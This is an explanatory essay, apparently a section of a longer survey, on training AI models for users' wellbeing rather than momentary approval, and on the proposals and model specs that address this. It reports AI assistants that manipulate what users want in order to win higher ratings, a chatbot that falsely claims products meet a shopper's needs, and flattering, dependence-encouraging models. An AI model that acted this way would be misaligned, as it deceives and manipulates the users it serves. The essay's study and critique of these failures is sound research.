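A third assistant never calls the bank and does little to soothe Marta. It spends the month persuading her that only timid people worry about debt. By the fourth week she believes it and is proud of leaving her letters unopened. She rates the sessions 6, 7, 8 and 9, and her weekly mood scores are −1, 1, 2 and 3. Looking back, she rates the month 9 out of 10.

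| Objective | Soothing | Practical | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session ratings | **34** | 26 | 30 |
| Pleasant moments over four weeks | **6** | 2 | 5 |
| Pleasant moments over eight weeks | 6 | **18** | 17 |
| Her rating at the end | 4 | 8 | **9** |
| Informed desires she began with | 2 | **8** | 2 |
| List of goods | 3 | **9** | 3 |

Her 9 is sincere, and nobody has deceived her about how much she owes. She has a different idea of what matters. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually turns its own objectives into its users' wishes and then appears to serve those wishes.

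In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his own plan had the same flaw, because a machine rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify them to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the argument about smiling faces. But this flaw is worse, since even a machine that recognized satisfaction perfectly would modify people this way.

Forbidding every change in what people want would be a mistake. Schools and parents change people's desires all the time, mostly with approval. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people form many of their preferences while acting on them. For example, after choosing between two things, people often come to value their choice more. The practical assistant also changes Marta if she ends the month more interested in her finances than she was at the start.

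### Whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores what happens when the system takes action *a* in situation *s* and ends up in situation *s*′. Carroll and colleagues let the function also depend on θ, the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change θ, so the same event can get a different score depending on whether the function uses θ from before or after the change.

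Their main example is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates the idea of seeing them and scores it −100. Once he has seen them, he believes them and scores each further one at 100. Suppose showing him nothing scores 0.

A designer might let Bob judge each step by the preferences he has at that moment:

total = *R*_θ₀ + *R*_θ₁ + *R*_θ₂ + …

Over three steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 0, so the system converts him. The further ahead it plans, the higher converting him scores.

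If only the later self's preferences count, the result is worse, because Bob's initial objection is ignored and converting him raises the total in a single step. Carroll and colleagues think standard preference training resembles this rule, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may already have influenced them.

Letting the earlier self decide would protect both Bob and Marta. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those habits, even if he would later have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes personalized assistants that treat a user's current preferences as fixed.

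People can also be wrong about what they will later be able to stand. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules in all and find a weakness in each.

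| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Changing them can pay off |
| The later self's | Any change that raises the final score pays off |
| The earlier self's | The person can't outgrow them |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on these |
| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
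| The person's at the next step only | The system ignores later costs |
| One set that the designer picks | The designer may pick badly |
| Every possible self's, all of whom must be at least as well off as with no system | There may be almost nothing the system can do |

The last rule, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, could misfire even though it sounds like the safest. Suppose two versions of Marta each score every option out of 10, one as she was at the start and the other as the persuasive assistant would make her.

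| | No assistant | Soothing | Practical | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta at the start | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Marta after persuasion | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Marta at the start vetoes the persuasive assistant, as one would hope. But the persuaded Marta thinks a month of paperwork is worse than nothing, so she vetoes the practical one. Only the soothing assistant passes, and it leaves the debt unchanged. The persuaded Marta's veto counts even if she never exists, because the rule covers every self that the system could bring about. A designer who leaves her out has decided that her change of mind was illegitimate. That may seem reasonable, but the rule was supposed to avoid such decisions.

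We can't make that decision from the mathematics. If Bob's feed offered him jazz, which he dislikes until he has heard some, the numbers could be the same, yet most people would think he had gained something. Assuming that preferences formed without an AI's influence are sound doesn't help either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes people whose moral choices shifted between sessions of a study. Some considered fewer factors in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they had stopped paying attention.

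Carroll and colleagues suspect that no rule is best in every case. They take some comfort in people's ability to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. A friend of Marta's would probably see that the persuasive assistant had not helped her. But the friend would be relying on a judgment about debt and about Marta, and a developer who wanted the assistant to do the same would have to build a similar judgment into its training.

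### In defense of the momentary preference

A company might reasonably go back to asking users which reply they like, because it can observe their answers but not what an informed Marta would want. It also wouldn't have to decide for millions of strangers that friendship matters more than a quiet evening. Marta is an adult who knew about the letters and preferred not to discuss them on a Sunday night. Every other objective in the table lets somebody, often a company with something to sell, overrule her.

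Economists have a more general version of this defense. As Kahneman and colleagues summarize it, nobody can measure pleasure directly, but rational people who want it will choose what gives them the most, so their choices provide all the information anyone needs.

Optimizing for momentary preferences also partly protects against the persuasive assistant. Marta rated its first session 6 and the soothing assistant's 9. A system optimized only for the next rating would have no incentive to accept a lower first rating to make Marta more agreeable by week four. Carroll and colleagues agree that short planning horizons rule out some kinds of influence, though they encourage others. Clickbait, for instance, wins the next click but loses the user's trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead will take that loss into account.

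The defense works best when people can see what they are choosing and the effects arrive quickly, as with a song or the tone of an email, and is weaker when the effects are slow or hard to trace. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses either toaster, and an observer couldn't tell from his choices which one hurts. Marta's memory is fine, but she could easily fail to connect a bad mood in week four with a pleasant chat in week one.

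A user's approval is weakest as evidence when the assistant has helped form the preference behind it, for much the same reason that the approval of Rawls's converts counted for little. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more a system can change what people want, the more a company needs evidence other than their use of the system.

Respecting Marta's choices doesn't require a company to rely on ratings, either. If she had said on the first Sunday, "Help me deal with this, even if I complain," that would have been a choice too, and her total ratings would have counted against an assistant that honored it.

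## Ways to specify wellbeing as an assistant's goal

Several groups have proposed goals for an assistant beyond pleasing its user. The proposals differ mainly in who decides what counts as a good result. Only one of the five below comes with a model that its inventors trained and tested on people.

### A mode that users choose

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one widely available mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. They define wellbeing as how far a conversation supports someone's life over time, which may differ from how the conversation feels. Users would have to opt in, and companies would keep the usual training for tasks like coding and summarizing.

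The user would also pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what it's told, a collaborator thinks the problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user. Suppose Ines wants help writing to her ex-boyfriend. A concierge would write the message. A collaborator might ask what reply she hopes for. A coach might remind her that she had wanted to keep her distance, ask what has changed, and then write the message if she still wants it.

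When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, using the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user can overrule it or switch roles. It should watch for patterns such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and point them out before suggesting outside help. Companies would publish what they optimize each mode for and repeat the same tests after every major update.

### Three signals to train on

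Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. After weeks of such answers, the user may have put off looking honestly at the relationship, and a rating of any single reply wouldn't show that. The researchers suggest three training signals that might show it, with very different costs.

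The easiest way is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing. A reply might earn points for leaving an uncertain question open, inviting the user to consider another point of view, or offering sympathy without endorsing the user's account. Researchers would still have to check that these features lead to results people care about. The features are also easy to produce without helping the user. For example, if inviting the user to consider another point of view earns a point, the assistant may ask a user five times in one evening how her ex sees things.

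A more expensive method is to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The assistant then gets a bonus after each reply:

bonus = prediction after the reply − prediction before it

Suppose the predictor starts with a 0.5 chance that the user will later be glad of the conversation. A soothing reply lowers this to 0.4, for a bonus of −0.1. A question about what the other person has actually said raises it to 0.7, for a bonus of 0.3. If the user later reports being glad, which counts as 1, the last bonus is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The total is 0.5, which is the real outcome minus the first prediction. Since the first prediction comes before the assistant has said anything, the bonuses can't make a worse conversation score higher than a better one. They only tell the assistant sooner which replies helped. (This is a simple version of what engineers call potential-based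 shaping.)

That guarantee depends on eventually collecting the real outcome. A developer who trained on the predictions alone would teach the assistant to raise the predicted outcomes, whether or not the real ones improved. If users who write "that's really clear, thanks" tend to do well, the assistant might learn to get everyone to write it. Somebody also has to decide what a good outcome is before training the predictor.

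The most expensive signal compares whole conversations by what happened afterward, preferring those that left people with less regret or a clearer view of their situation. The developer has to wait weeks for the answers, and individual comparisons are very noisy. In Luettgau's trial, giving GPT-4o a user's background improved wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations. If we picked one person who had that help and one who didn't, the chance that the first had the higher wellbeing would be

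Φ(0.05/√2) ≈ 0.51

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. That is almost a coin toss. Even for an effect as large as Therabot's advantage over a waiting list, about 0.85, the chance is only 73%. Detecting an effect of 0.05 reliably takes about 6,300 people in each group. A large company could find them, but a small one probably couldn't. Asking about the particular problem someone brought may show larger differences than a general wellbeing questionnaire.

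### The objections, and paternalism in particular

Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. One is that most users want ordinary preference training, and that an assistant that tries to serve their long-term good may be intrusive. They reply that preference training can remain the default. Another is that long-term outcomes are hard to measure and that collecting data on them threatens privacy. They want follow-ups to be voluntary and minimal, and point out that companies already optimize for metrics such as retention without anyone auditing the effects. This is a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't make long-term outcomes easier to measure.

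Some people would rather change the menus and reminders around the model than change its training. Anderson and colleagues think both are necessary, because a model trained to seek approval will keep undermining whatever the company builds around it.

They answer the concern about paternalism by letting users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and overrule it. This addresses interference quite well. If Ines asked for a coach and can ignore its advice, nobody has overridden her choice about the message.

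Ines chose a coach, but she didn't choose the standard it was trained to meet. If that standard rewards leaving uncertain questions open, her coach may avoid telling her plainly that the relationship is over, even though she may have chosen a coach to hear that. Anderson and colleagues admit that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels can still steer people, and they want these audited. An audit could show that the coach matches its description, but not that Ines shares the description's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues also list progress toward the user's goals as an outcome, and giving it the most weight would let Ines set more of the standard.

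An opt-in coach would also miss some of the people they worry about most. They cite press reports of users who became delusional while a chatbot stayed enthusiastic, even after the users mentioned losing sleep. Someone enjoying such a conversation is unlikely to switch to a coach. Forcing the switch would bring back the paternalism, so the ordinary mode needs some limits.

### Rating a conversation after seeing the result

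In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a better time to ask people for ratings. People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so a model can get high ratings by making the outcome sound better than it will be.

Researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. In a typical case, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which televisions have it. During training, a language model played the shopper and chose a product. It then compared the service of different chatbots, either right after the conversation or after learning whether the product met the requirement. When no television had 8K, a chatbot trained on the immediate comparisons claimed that two did, while one trained on the later comparisons said that none did.

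The researchers gave a score of −1 if the purchase didn't meet the shopper's requirement and 0 if the shopper bought nothing. Otherwise, they divided the price of the cheapest suitable set by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable set cost $800 scored 0.8. Then 200 people tried the two kinds of chatbot.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
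| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

Training on hindsight doesn't require waiting for real consequences, since a model can simulate them. The simulation must leave out the conversation so that the chatbot's boasting can't influence it. The simulator may still be wrong about televisions, but training won't reward the chatbot for boasting.

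This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but the task was much easier than advising Ines, because people can check whether a television has 8K but not whether she should have written to her ex. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. They also assume in their mathematics that a person's preferences are fixed. So hindsight helps against false expectations but not against an assistant that changes what people want, like the one that persuaded Marta not to worry about her debts.

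### Needs, flourishing and roles

In "Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment" (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues argue that developers should examine the relationship between an assistant and its user as well as individual replies, because each influences the other over time. Their standard draws on a psychological theory in which people need to feel competent, to direct their own lives and to be close to others. They warn that a system could use social cues to win higher ratings or longer chats even when this harms the user's wellbeing. Their approach gives developers useful things to look for but not a score to maximize. If developers created a score by asking users how competent they felt, an assistant could raise it by praising bad work.

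*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that developers have concentrated on preventing harm, which leaves a large range of behavior that is safe but not especially good for anyone. It proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing, with users and communities deciding what flourishing means. The paper compares this to hiring a lawyer or doctor for their better judgment while keeping the final decision.

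Some writers distinguish a system that users authorize to hold them to their own long-term goals from one whose goals are chosen for them. The distinction is right, but it is harder to apply when a user disagrees with her community. A religious community might want an assistant that encourages a grieving member to find comfort in faith, while the member wants to talk about her doubts. Letting her choose her own assistant would settle this in her favor, and the community might reasonably feel that it had lost its say.

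Laukkonen and colleagues also hope that aiming for flourishing will keep models away from faults like sycophancy without developers having to fix each one separately. They argue by analogy with positive psychology, which has reduced some psychiatric symptoms by building strengths. The hypothesis is reasonable, but results from people are weak evidence about language models.

In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit the assistant's role. A good tutor, for example, doesn't write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil would like that. The people affected by a role would agree on its standards, much as professions agree on codes of conduct. This approach suits mood because tact means something different for a tutor than for a bereavement counselor. It also explains why Ines might accept bluntness from a coach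 that would annoy her from a calendar app.

Because companies choose their assistant's role, they can avoid a counselor's standards by calling the product a friend or a game. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) would rule out some of this by requiring that users be fully confident that an assistant in a coaching or advising role is working only for their goals, without conflicts of interest and under their continued direction. A companion app that earns more when people stay up chatting would have trouble meeting that requirement.

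| Proposal | What developers would optimize | Who supplies the standard | Data needed | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing mode | Results over weeks or longer | The user picks the role; the developer picks the measures | Scored replies, predictions, follow-ups | The assistant learns phrases that score well |
| Hindsight feedback | Ratings given once the result is known | Whoever gives the rating | Real or simulated results | The assistant changes what people want |
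| Socioaffective alignment | Users' psychological needs | A theory of needs, and the user | Records of long relationships | Users feel competent without being so |
| Positive alignment | Flourishing | Users and communities | Selected texts, new tests | A company's ideal passes for the community's |
| Role norms | Conduct that suits the role | The people the role affects | Agreed standards and examples | A company picks the least demanding role |

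### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the guidance on five values. Models should stay faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care, none of which is a mood. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

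*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the changes, reports that OpenAI rejects both a model that optimizes for immediate approval and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can raise the possibility that they will regret it and help them think. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

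This is close to a rule against acting on inferred targets. It would have helped Nora, whose assistant predicted that she wanted to be calm and acted as if she had said so. But other parts of the Spec are more permissive of this. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants the model to adjust to what it knows about a user, silently or naturally when possible. Silent adjustment is fine for a fact like Nora's vegetarian diet, but less so for her poor sleep.

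Companies that build on OpenAI's models can also set a target. OpenAI (2025), the version from the previous October, puts developers' instructions above users' when the two conflict, and Mowshowitz reports that this ranking is basically unchanged. A company could therefore tell its telephone assistant to calm every caller, and a caller who wanted to stay angry would have less authority over the model than the company. OpenAI's fixed limits rule out using its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy, but a soothing voice probably wouldn't breach them.

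OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* treats emotional reliance as a safety concern alongside psychosis, mania, self-harm and suicide. To address these concerns, the company trained ChatGPT to calm conversations with people in distress and, when appropriate, to encourage them to contact friends, family or a professional. It also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. By training ChatGPT to calm people in distress, OpenAI set a target for the user's mood, though a limited one.

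Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to people's lives. It may give emotional support, but it should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives and regards moralizing as disrespectful. The constitution doesn't specify a target mood for users either.

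Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a programming lesson. That test is sensible for code, but when someone chats with the model every night, the model has to guess what they would think of the habit if they considered it carefully. Under OpenAI's rule, the model would raise the subject with the user. That seems better when the answer is unclear, though people may not welcome the subject every evening.

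Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's revision have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed instructions such as the one to love humanity when it cut its guidance on style.

### Whether models follow the rules

Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) cites the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which broke rules OpenAI had already published. The project tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

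In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported its own tests on sensitive conversations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of replies falling short of the behavior OpenAI wanted dropped by 65% to 80%. That is a large improvement by OpenAI's standard, but the percentage doesn't show how many bad replies remain. An 80% drop could mean going from 10% of replies to 2%, or from 1% to 0.2%. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an outside group, Common Sense Media, tested OpenAI's later service for teenagers and found that it failed in five key areas.

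*INTIMA* (2025) tests how models respond when people treat them as companions. In some of its prompts, users turn to an assistant in grief, describe their loneliness or react to the assistant's constant cheerfulness. The four models tested gave replies that encouraged companionship much more often than replies that set limits. Newer models may do better.

Hilliard and colleagues' Flourishing AI Benchmark (2025) takes a wider view. It asks models questions about seven areas of life, including relationships, health, money, meaning and faith, and combines the scores with a geometric mean. For seven scores, this is the seventh root of their product, and it penalizes a weak area more than an ordinary average does. A model that scored 90 in six areas and 10 in one would get

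(90⁶ × 10)^(1/7) ≈ 66

instead of 79. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100, and none did well enough in every area. But including faith as a seventh of a good life is a choice that many users would dispute, and so is leaving it out.

All of these tests score what a model writes. None tracks whether users end up better off, so they resemble the easiest to collect of Anderson's three signals. They can show that an assistant flatters people, but a high score is only indirect evidence that it helps them.

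### One possible specification

The following rules combine parts of these proposals. They are an illustration, and nobody has tested them together.

1. Help with the goal the user states. If the goal is unclear and the difference matters, ask.
2. Aim for a particular mood only if the user has named it or agreed to it. Otherwise, be tactful and leave the mood alone.
3. Don't deceive the user with false statements, undeserved praise or the omission of a fact they need for a decision.
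4. Don't encourage dependence by prolonging a conversation the user wants to end or by discouraging contact with other people.
5. If a request seems to work against the user's own goals, say so once, with the reason, and then respect their decision. Emergencies are an exception.
6. Measure success by asking volunteers some weeks later whether the help served the goal they stated at the time.

Rules 2, 3 and 4 are limits, not penalties. Suppose an honest reply scores 5 for progress toward a user's goal and a comforting lie scores 8. If the developer subtracts 2 points for deception, the lie still scores higher, 6 to 5. A limit rules out the lie whatever its score.

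Rule 6 adapts hindsight feedback by measuring success against the original goal, so persuading Marta to stop caring about her debts wouldn't count. The drawback is that an assistant gets no credit for helping someone find a better goal.

A developer couldn't verify rule 2 just by reading the assistant's instructions, because a target can be implicit. To find an implicit target, the developer would have to give some users the old version of the assistant and others the new version, then ask both groups how they felt afterward.

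Owen's brother died three weeks ago. Owen writes to the assistant that he misses his brother, but he doesn't ask for anything or state a goal. Under rule 2, the assistant shouldn't try to cheer him up. It can say it's sorry and ask what his brother was like, or whether Owen would like help with anything. If Owen says he only wants to talk, talking becomes the goal.

Two months later, Owen is still writing every night and has stopped answering his sister's calls. The assistant hasn't discouraged him from calling her, so it hasn't broken rule 4. If he said he wanted to stay close to her, the assistant may mention this under rule 5. If he never did, the rules don't cover whether it should bring her up. They also don't specify how many nights of company amount to dependence.

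Then Owen pastes in some old messages and asks the assistant to write to him as his brother. He knows who is really writing, so this isn't deception. It might comfort him, or it might make the death harder to accept. He has stated a goal and the assistant can meet it, so the rules seem to allow it. But they don't help much in deciding whether it is a good idea.

**An anxious user before an exam.** At ten the night before a 9 a.m. chemistry exam, Leila asks the assistant to help her calm down so that she can sleep. She has said what mood she wants and why, so the assistant can suggest a breathing exercise or talk her through a quiet routine. Her last three practice scores were 48, 52 and 55, and the pass mark is 60. If she asks whether she will pass, the assistant can't promise that she will, but it can truthfully say that her scores are rising and that sleep will help.

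Suppose the assistant notices that she hasn't studied a topic worth a fifth of the marks. She wants to be calm, but she presumably also wants to pass, and an hour's work might make the difference. Rule 3 favors telling her, because she needs the fact to decide whether to go to bed. At two in the morning, when studying would probably do more harm than good, she may have no real decision left to make. The right answer changes somewhere between ten and two, but the rules don't include a cutoff. Asking whether she wants to hear about a problem doesn't help much either, because the question reveals that there is one.

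**A user who only wants cheering up.** Sam comes home from a bad day at work and asks the assistant to cheer him up without talking about work. This is the easiest of the three cases. The assistant can tell jokes or recommend a silly film. It can't tell him that his manager is jealous of his talent unless it has reason to believe that. It can write a ridiculous speech praising him if he asks for one, since neither of them would take it seriously.

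If Sam does this every evening for a month and has said he wants to find a new job, the assistant can remind him of that once. If he still wants jokes, the assistant keeps telling them, and he may be in the same job a year later. Someone who thinks wellbeing should come first will see this as a failure of the rules. It is a risk of letting Sam decide, though he could reduce it by choosing a coach and asking it to be more persistent.

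Sam decides that sending a cruel message to a colleague would cheer him up, and asks the assistant to help write it. The assistant can warn him that he may regret it, but if he insists, rule 5 requires it to respect his decision. None of the six rules protects the colleague. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people, and this specification needs them too.
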